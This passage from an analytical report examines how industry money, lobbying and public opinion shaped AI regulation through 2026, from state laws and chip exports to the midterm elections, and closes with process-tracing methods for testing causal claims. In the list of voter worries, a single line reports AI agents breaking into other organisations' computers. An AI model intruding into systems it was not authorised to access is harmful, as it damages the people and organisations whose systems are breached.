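| Companies | 4.0 |
| Trade associations | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
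| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies. Trade associations cited about as many research articles as companies, but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with the associations making the legal arguments. Citing one's own organisation was common among all kinds of commenter, but 38 of the 779 organisations studied made more than half of these citations.

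These results are evidence against one account of how industry influences regulators, but they do not show that industry has little influence. A company may describe unpublished facts about its own models without citing a source, and this method would not count them. Officials may also pay more attention to a comment from OpenAI with two citations than to one from a small charity with twenty. Tran and colleagues describe earlier work by Love, who examined 854 federal rules and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, so a citation in the final rule does not prove that the comment influenced it.

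Companies can also reach officials in private. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. To find out which groups influenced policy, a researcher would need to compare what each group asked for with successive drafts of the rules.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies that lose in a state can ask Congress to override the state's law. CCIA argues that different rules in 50 states would be especially hard on small businesses. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would come from tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

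In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates how much senators agreed, because a compromise between two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, had just collapsed, and once the ban was certain to fail even Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it. Many opponents also had concerns other than catastrophe. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI could copy, while Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers. The vote strongly suggests that a broad coalition can defeat the technology industry, but it is weak evidence that senators feared AI would escape human control.

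*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports another attempt that November, which also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the steps that followed, including a March 2026 White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard". None of these steps was a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argued that the administration could not override state laws without one.

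The pressure may have worked anyway. In 2024 Colorado passed a law mainly about discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the law before any court had ruled. According to EPIC, the new version removed many important requirements for safety and testing. But businesses in Colorado had objected to the law long before the lawsuits, so the state might have rewritten it even if no one had sued.

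The clearest federal intervention was in Utah. A Republican state legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill much like SB 53, with public safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. California had enacted similar duties five months earlier, so a bill with modest demands can still fail if somebody powerful opposes it. Republican voters still chose Fiefia over a sitting state senator in a primary that June.

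U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators wrote to oppose overriding state laws. In July, the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers regarding transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

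On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that she was also planning audits and disclosures for recursive self-improvement. The election helps explain why she could consider going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. It does not explain why she planned to add rules on recursive self-improvement, a danger that AI companies themselves had been warning about that autumn.

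By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law to override the states' AI rules. At a debate in Washington, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that override was not a goal in itself and that companies wanted a consistent national approach. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia said "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's approach would give Schruers a national minimum but still let the states' rules differ.

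### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised to set up internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee at each company responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

Google, Meta and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. Two years later they promised to have audits that no law required. The incidents of that summer may have convinced them that audits were worthwhile, or they may have objected in 2024 less to audits than to letting the state punish them for the results. If the incidents did convince them, they should now accept a statute that requires the same audits and penalizes companies for skipping them. If they oppose such a statute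 and say the accord makes it unnecessary, they will be using a safety measure in the way Yew and Judge describe.

### Europe's rules for foundation models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. At a summit in England on 1 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Less than three weeks later, the three governments circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models and proposing codes of conduct instead.

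These governments had just endorsed the risk belief in public, so their opposition needs another explanation. The French company Mistral, founded that April, and the German company Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American developers, and both lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. The governments may also have sincerely believed that depending on foreign AI would make Europe less safe, a belief that national champions have good reason to encourage.

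They won only part of what they wanted. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on some duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of the larger models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The models Mistral had released by then were far below the threshold, so the strictest rules fell mainly on American companies. Basing the threshold on computing power also suited people worried about the most capable models.

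Europe has since postponed a different part of the act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the delay became law in July 2026, according to *The National Law Review*. The duties for stand-alone systems will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The same law banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

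The Commission said that companies needed more time because the technical standards were not ready, which was true. But the choice of which rules to postpone also fits the companies' interests. Thousands of European businesses would have had to comply with the high-risk duties, which Europe postponed, while few European companies build models large enough for the strictest rules on general-purpose AI, which it did not postpone. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in 2025 that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, up from €113 million in 2023.

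What these groups write in public may not reflect what they believe. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) examines 857 submissions to the Commission's consultations on AI between February 2020 and April 2021. It suggests that even business associations with good access to officials may express stronger concerns in public when they are unsure their private contacts are working. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an earlier study of 302 responses to the draft act, which found that different kinds of group framed their concerns in distinct ways. Neither study shows which submissions changed the law.

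### Selling chips to China

In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of the most advanced chips for training AI, because officials believed AI would make China's armed forces more dangerous. The month before, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had argued that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Nvidia, which made most of these chips, had warned investors that new restrictions could cost it $400 million in sales in one quarter.

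No large industry or popular campaign had demanded the ban. Security officials put the idea into policy, using existing powers that did not require a new law from Congress. When Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to comply with the rules, officials tightened them in October 2023 to cover those chips too. Nvidia was much richer than the people who wanted the controls, but at the time it had little influence over the officials who wrote them.

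Nvidia's influence grew under Trump. In April 2025 the new administration restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, but reversed the decision in July after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. That December, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the technology company Tencent, but none of the approved chips had shipped by then.

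Administration officials argued for selling the chips on the grounds that Chinese companies would remain dependent on American technology if they could buy from Nvidia, and Chinese chip makers would have fewer customers. Someone who feared China's progress in AI could support the sales for this reason. Nvidia had an obvious reason to spread the argument, but officials might have found it convincing anyway. It would help to know whether those who adopted it did so before or after Huang spoke to them.

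The controls began to tighten again in November 2026. *The New York Times* had reported that American officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's customers, of working for Chinese intelligence and having a close relationship with Huang. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other companies on a list that restricts exports to them. Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and announced new checks on where its chips go.

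By December, the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. A ban written into law would be harder for Nvidia to undo, because persuading the president would no longer be enough. The scandal gave legislators new reason to doubt that the administration was enforcing its own rules, and it made Nvidia harder to defend. Fear of China's military had been common in both parties since before 2022, so it cannot explain why Congress moved when it did.

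## Money, public opinion and the 2026 United States elections

In 2026 the AI industry spent heavily to influence who won seats in the Congress that will decide on chip exports and AI safety. On 3 November Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Most voters were worried about AI, while some of the largest donors wanted the government to regulate it lightly. The elections are therefore a partial test of whether industry money can outweigh public concern, since AI money supported both sides and voters had many other reasons for their choices.

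### Two networks with AI money

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It wants a light national standard that overrides state AI laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI. By June 2026 the network had $100 million linked to the firm and $25 million from the Brockmans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

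The Leading the Future network copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to support its allies in both parties and attack its critics. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* explains that the ads focus on whatever voters care about, even if that means never mentioning the industry. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. In Texas, American Mission's ads praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs.

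Public First wants stricter rules for AI. Two former congressmen lead it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" that made his side engage, a reaction Baumgartner and colleagues would have expected. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First early in 2026. Scripps News later reported that the network's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

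The table gives the totals that NDTV Profit published after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

The networks' own spending totals add up to $117 million. The writer Molly White's tracker counted only $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The networks' totals probably include spending that the tracker leaves out, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. The count of winners is also provisional, because two of Leading the Future's races were undecided when NDTV Profit published it.

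### What the win rates hide

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent, but this does not show that Leading the Future was more effective. Many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance. Even if its money has no effect at all, it can expect

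40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 winners,

which is one more than Leading the Future had.

The network often supported candidates who were already ahead. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists the front-runners for Republican Senate nominations in Louisiana and Oklahoma, two solidly Republican states. Public First supported fewer candidates and put much of its money into one difficult primary, which lowered its win rate.

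Spending on safe seats can still be worthwhile because the primary effectively chooses the legislator and has fewer voters to reach than the general election. A donor may also care more about access to the winner than about who wins. To measure whether the money changed any results, a researcher would have to compare the supported candidates with similar candidates in similar seats whom neither network supported.

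### A legislator who lost and a senator who lost

Alex Bores, the New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the June Democratic primary would in effect decide the seat. Leading the Future made him its first target and spent more than $8 million against him. Its ads attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bores said he had left Palantir because of those contracts, and pointed out that one of the company's founders had donated to Leading the Future.

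Bores's loss in the primary is weak evidence that industry money can defeat public concern about AI. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores's supporters had more money than his opponents, since Public First spent about $15 million on his behalf.

The attack may even have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from leading when the network singled him out and that the attention helped his campaign. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits and came within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin attributes the rise to the backlash, but the $15 million spent in support of Bores could also explain it.

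Leading the Future may have cared less about Bores's seat than about other legislators who were considering an AI law. Those who watched the race learned that such a law could bring $8 million of attack ads but also $15 million of support. The attack also lost the network a second planned gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI's employees protested.

In South Carolina, the industry supported a candidate instead of attacking one. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate, she said "we need to build data centers", the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her, though NDTV Profit puts the figure at $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews,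 called her "Data Center Darline", and an ad by a group supporting Democrats claimed that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign".

Graham lost with 46.5 per cent of the vote, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. The super PACs failed to save her seat, but they stepped in as it began to look vulnerable, so we cannot conclude that their support caused her defeat. She was also new to the job and running in a very bad year for her party.

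The industry's ads in New York were about immigration, while in South Carolina Graham's opponents used the industry's money as an argument against her. Money may work better when voters do not connect it with an unpopular industry, though two races are too few to establish this.

### The retreat from close races

Five days before the vote, Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had probably realised how unpopular AI had become.

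This explanation fits Leading the Future better than Public First. Most voters agreed with Public First's call for stricter rules, yet it also largely stayed out of general elections. Both networks wanted allies in both parties, and helping one party win a close seat could have antagonized the other. Leading the Future said money had more effect in primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. All three reasons may have played a part.

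Because of this retreat, the November results show less about the influence of AI money than they might seem to. Races in which the industry did not spend cannot show whether its money outweighs public concern.

### What worried voters

Two thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that, in the same poll, 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. However, the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question as covering both AI and data centres. If so, the answers cannot distinguish concerns about data centres, such as noise, from concerns about AI itself.

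Several worries contributed to this opposition.

- **Data centres and bills.** Three quarters of voters in the NBC poll would oppose a data centre in their community. Many Americans blame AI for rising electricity bills.
- **Jobs.** Voters told pollsters that they feared AI would eventually take their work. Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, describe growing hostility among young people, who see entry-level jobs disappearing.
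- **Hacking.** Public concern grew during a year in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The backlash against data centres was growing at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the hacking added.
- **Catastrophe.** Some candidates spoke about it openly. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said technology executives were building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

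A survey in August 2026 asked 1,000 adults to explain their views of data centres in their own words. According to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of water or power. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Electricity bills, which many politicians emphasised, came up less often than that distrust.

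### A fear of AI or a dislike of the building

A voter might oppose a data centre because of an interest, such as keeping her electricity bill down, or because of a risk belief, such as the belief that AI could escape human control. Job fears are harder to classify because everyone has an interest in keeping a job, but whether AI threatens that job depends on a forecast that the voter may accept or reject.

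On the same day as the congressional elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, and they chose the restriction in 40. The results cannot be used to tell whether voters feared AI itself or were concerned only about their utility bills and their view, because both groups would support a local ban. If the company builds 500 miles away instead, a voter concerned only about her bills and view should lose interest, while one who fears AI should be just as worried and should want a national law.

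CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Beliefs about AI therefore seem to have affected opinions of data centres, but anger about a construction site could also lead people to dislike AI. The August survey suggests that local and environmental reasons were more common than fear of AI itself, and "broad distrust" includes worries much milder than catastrophe.

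Before the election, in September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). However, respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and few people have to choose between a safety rule and something else they want.

### The swing to the Democrats

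Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of them had campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* explains. Other kinds of large donors also lost. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Brown, and Elon Musk spent $205 million on the losing side of the Texas Senate race.

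The exit polls do not measure how many votes the issue changed. Suppose 56 of every 100 voters call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, and 4 of them switch from the Republican to the Democrat because of it. The margin between the candidates then moves by 8 points, enough to decide a close race. The poll would give the same 56 per cent if nobody had switched.

Most Republicans in the CBS poll also opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to Hinojosa. She told voters that the pause was "in name only", and some permits did continue, so his defeat does not show what a more convincing change of position would have achieved.

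The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people often adopt the views of politicians they already like. Someone who had decided to vote for Hinojosa because of petrol prices might have come to dislike data centres by listening to her.

The 41 local measures are better evidence about public opinion, because voters could restrict a data centre without choosing a party. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that Build American AI, a nonprofit that shares backers with Leading the Future, announced in September that it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres. It is unclear how much of this money went to places with a measure on the ballot. Those places were also atypical, since a measure is more likely to reach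 the ballot where many people already want it.

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzales-Torres, who beat him. The national swing to the Democrats cannot explain why a Democratic incumbent lost, though voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

### What Anthropic paid for

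Public First's political work is based on the belief that AI poses risks, and much of its money comes from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. If nobody at Anthropic feared AI, the company would have had less reason to pay for a campaign for stricter rules that would also apply to it. But Anthropic could also gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

In the Illinois primaries in March, the two networks spent about $1 million each on opposite sides of Jesse Jackson Jr.'s campaign for Congress. But both opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology and higher taxes on the rich, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger. In *AI Is the New AIPAC*, Andrabi (2026)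 attacked such spending as another case of corporate money distorting democracy.

Someone can sincerely fear catastrophe without supporting every rule that restricts AI companies. They may want outside tests of the most capable models but think that higher taxes would not make those models safer. Foushee also co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so she may have seemed a more useful ally than a newcomer. But a company that wanted moderate rules and low taxes would have chosen the same candidates. It would be more revealing if Public First supported a candidate whose proposals would cost Anthropic more than its rivals.

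Gifts from individuals are somewhat better evidence of belief. Anthropic employees had given Bores's campaign $168,500 by early 2026, and Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Many of these donors own Anthropic shares, but they supported a cause that could lower the value of those shares, as did the employees behind the open letter on pacing.

Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to Public First's nonprofit arm on the condition that it not use the money for elections. Such a gift can still help a campaign indirectly. If a nonprofit has $10 million and plans to spend half of it on public education and half on elections, a gift of $5 million for education lets it spend all of its own $10 million on elections.

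Anthropic's money also limits what the elections can show about ideas. Because it supported the side that shared the public's concern about AI, the 2026 results do not show how candidates who wanted stricter rules would have fared against Leading the Future without a rich backer. Gilens and Page found that average citizens have little influence over policy in general. Testing whether they have as little over AI policy would require looking at what Congress does on questions where the public disagrees with both networks.

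### What the winners promised

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the evidence about how the winners will govern is mostly promises. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Foushee promised to regulate chatbots and require transparency from AI developers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressive caucus, said Democrats must make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and that Senator Ed Markey promised subpoenas for technology executives.

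Some candidates Leading the Future supported have made statements about AI that its donors would not welcome. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who came out in favour of state AI regulation after becoming governor-elect of Florida. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" and said AI might cure cancer but could also "destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, was closer to the network's position and stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Public statements are easy to make, and votes on a bill to override state AI laws will be more informative.

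States and cities can act sooner. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new data centres in Texas, where about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity opening by 2030 was due to be built. A moratorium there could delay AI development if computing power is scarce, but companies might build in another state. They might also avoid local measures by building elsewhere, and those measures restrict where companies put their computers without regulating the models that run on them.

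After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that a federal law on AI models would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump could still veto a law that passed. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028. Its donors need only 41 senators to block a law, and these could include senators from states where AI is unpopular if voters there care more about other issues.

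## Observations that would show whether ideas alone change AI development

A senator who helps block an AI law in 2027 may doubt that AI is dangerous, or she may fear millions of dollars in attack ads at the next election. In public she will probably mention only the doubt. To find out which reason mattered, a researcher might use process tracing, which checks a single case for the steps that each explanation implies. Jacobs (2011) recommends this method in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories* and warns against relying on what decision-makers say about themselves.

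### Why public statements are weak evidence

Officials and executives have good reason to present a self-interested decision as a matter of principle, so a researcher who relies on speeches will usually overstate the influence of ideas. Honest people can mislead a researcher too, because people often adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done. A politician who votes for an AI law to keep her seat may later find the arguments for it convincing and tell an interviewer that she acted on conviction. To detect the mistake, a researcher would need a record of what she believed before the vote.

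Comparing many people does not easily separate the effects of ideas from those of interests, because people's beliefs tend to match their interests. Jacobs points out that voters elect candidates who already share their views. Investors may likewise choose a chief executive who sincerely believes that AI is safe enough to build quickly.

Money is also easier to measure than belief. Suppose half the variation in a survey of executives' fears is random error, because the questions were vague or the executives answered carelessly. A simple regression would then estimate the effect of fear at half its true size. Statistics can therefore understate the influence of ideas, even though speeches can overstate it.

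### Private records, timing and consistency

People speak more freely in private. Yuen Foong Khong used minutes and letters from the Vietnam War to show that American officials repeatedly compared Vietnam with Munich and Korea when they privately discussed what to do.

Gaps in such records can be just as informative. When German officials designed the first public pension scheme in 1889, they thought of it as insurance and planned to build up a fund. Jacobs found no record that they discussed whether a later government might raid it. Officials in other countries, who did not think of pensions as insurance, did worry about this. The German fund was gone within 30 years. Thinking of pensions as insurance seems to have kept the German officials from noticing the risk.

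Suppose an AI company says it delayed a model because the model was dangerous. If the minutes of its directors' meetings discuss a chip shortage at length and never mention what the model might do, the shortage is a better explanation. But minutes can also mislead, since directors may talk about safety to win over colleagues or because they expect a court to read the minutes.

The order of events can rule out some motives. In 1925 British ministers proposed a pension scheme with a large fund, although a scheme without one would have given voters bigger pensions sooner. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they did not trust politicians to leave it alone, and Jacobs found no sign that ministers considered it again. Electoral motives are a poor explanation of this result, because the ministers who needed votes had proposed the less popular option and it was removed by civil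 servants who did not need them. A researcher studying a delay at an AI company would look for the date on which the delay became almost certain. If a senator threatened the company a week later, the threat did not cause the delay unless the directors had expected it.

Researchers can also follow the same people through many decisions while their incentives change. Judith Goldstein found that after the Second World War, American presidents and Congress kept cutting tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and well-organised industries lobbied for protection. An AI executive would be similarly persistent if she argued for slower development when her company was behind, when it was ahead and when it was about to sell shares. If she argued for it only when her company was ahead, her beliefs would explain less of her position.

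An executive who sincerely believes in an idea should still sometimes change her mind. Peter Hall found that British officials held on to Keynesian economics through years of poor results in the 1970s, and gave it up when high inflation and high unemployment arrived together, which the theory could not explain. A researcher has to decide in advance what should change the executive's mind, or almost anything she does will seem consistent with sincere belief.

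The details of a decision can show how much someone was willing to sacrifice for a belief. Alastair Iain Johnston asked whether new ideas about security explained why China began to join arms-control agreements. Many Chinese officials had met Western arms-control experts beforehand, so new ideas were a possible explanation. But China mostly joined agreements that required little sacrifice from its armed forces, and rejected those that would have constrained them. Johnston concluded that contact with the new ideas could not account for the change. There is similar reason to doubt that ideas explain a company's pledges if it signs only those that would not delay its products.

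### Tests a claim must pass and tests that nearly prove it

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sorts such clues into four tests by what passing or failing each one implies. The examples in the table apply these tests to the claim that fear of AI led a company to delay a model without help from any interest group.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
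| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | The chief executive had recently spoken about the danger |
| Hoop | Somewhat more likely | Almost certainly false | The people who ordered the delay already believed in the danger |
| Smoking gun | Almost certainly true | Somewhat less likely | The delay was costly, and no incident, law or organised pressure came before it |
| Doubly decisive | Almost certainly true, and its rivals false | Almost certainly false | Of many similar companies, only those chosen by lot to hear a warning delay their models |

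Other explanations of the delay have hoop tests too. If the idea caused the delay by influencing a group, some group must have changed its position beforehand, or the directors must have expected one to. If safety was only a pretext, the company must have had another reason strong enough to make it delay the model.

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, cautions that no test settles a question completely. Records may be missing or wrong, and an explanation that nobody has considered may fit better. Several explanations can also be true at once. Bennett's example is a sneeze, which may come from an allergy, a cold, a bright light or some combination. A company may delay a model both because its founder is afraid and because its engineers threaten to leave. A letter from the engineers making that threat would not show that the founder's fear made no difference. A clearer question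 is whether the company would have delayed the model without any group's support, because the answer is either yes or no.

### Putting numbers on a smoking gun

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Let D be the claim that belief in the danger can slow an AI company directly, and let E be a costly slowdown with no incident, law or organised pressure behind it. Then

P(D given E) = P(D) × P(E if D) / [P(D) × P(E if D) + P(not D) × P(E if not D)].

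Suppose a researcher starts by giving D a probability of 25 per cent. She thinks that a company whose leaders fear AI has a 30 per cent chance of slowing down in this way in a given year if ideas can act alone, and a 3 per cent chance if they need groups. These numbers are invented. If she sees such a slowdown, the probability of D becomes

0.25 × 0.30 / (0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.03) = 0.075 / 0.0975 = 77 per cent.

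If she watches the company for a year and sees no slowdown, it becomes

0.25 × 0.70 / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.97) = 0.175 / 0.9025 = 19 per cent.

The slowdown is ten times as likely if D is true, so seeing it changes her view a great deal. Not seeing it changes her view only a little, because most companies will not slow down in any one year even if ideas can act alone.

People will mostly disagree about the 3 per cent, which covers every cause the researcher has missed, such as a secret legal threat or a shortage of chips. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 nearly fits E, but it came after an open letter from AI company employees. A sceptic might therefore replace 3 per cent with 15 per cent, and the delay would then raise the probability of D only from 25 to 40 per cent.

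The researcher also has to count the companies that carried on. Suppose she watches five companies for two years, which gives ten chances to see a slowdown, and sees exactly one. If the companies decide independently, the probability of this is

- 10 × 0.30 × 0.70⁹ = 12 per cent if D is true
- 10 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹ = 23 per cent if D is false

The probability of D then falls from 25 to 15 per cent. The single slowdown looked like strong evidence for D on its own, but it now counts against D because she should have seen about three if D were true. If she had seen two, the probability would have risen to 71 per cent. A weaker version of D, in which ideas slow a company only one year in ten, would fit a single slowdown better.

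A researcher who wrote only about the company that slowed down would have reported 77 per cent. Readers often cannot check for this problem, because most of the articles Swinkels reviewed do not state a research design.

Weak clues can also add up. If five independent clues are each twice as likely if D is true as if it is false, together they raise the probability of D from 25 per cent to 91 per cent. Five speeches by the same chief executive would not have this effect, because the last four would add little to the first.

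### The pause that seemed to follow a letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen tests of AI models into a capabilities index. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on 29 February 2024. Someone who saw only the index might conclude that the letter had caused a pause almost twice as long as it requested.

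The companies' decisions do not support that conclusion. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he also criticised the letter, and OpenAI might have waited anyway. Investors also kept funding AI developers. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

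Rivals were also catching up. In Epoch AI's data, Google's PaLM 2 scored 114.7 in May, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July and its Claude Instant scored 121.1 in August, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. Training these models did not violate the letter's terms, because all were weaker than GPT-4. GPT-4 probably led for so long because it had started so far ahead.

The index could hardly have shown a six-month pause even if one had happened. Models of the kind available in 2023 were improving by about 6 points a year, so a pause would have reduced the gain by about 3 points. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, so even when GPT-4 lost its lead is uncertain.

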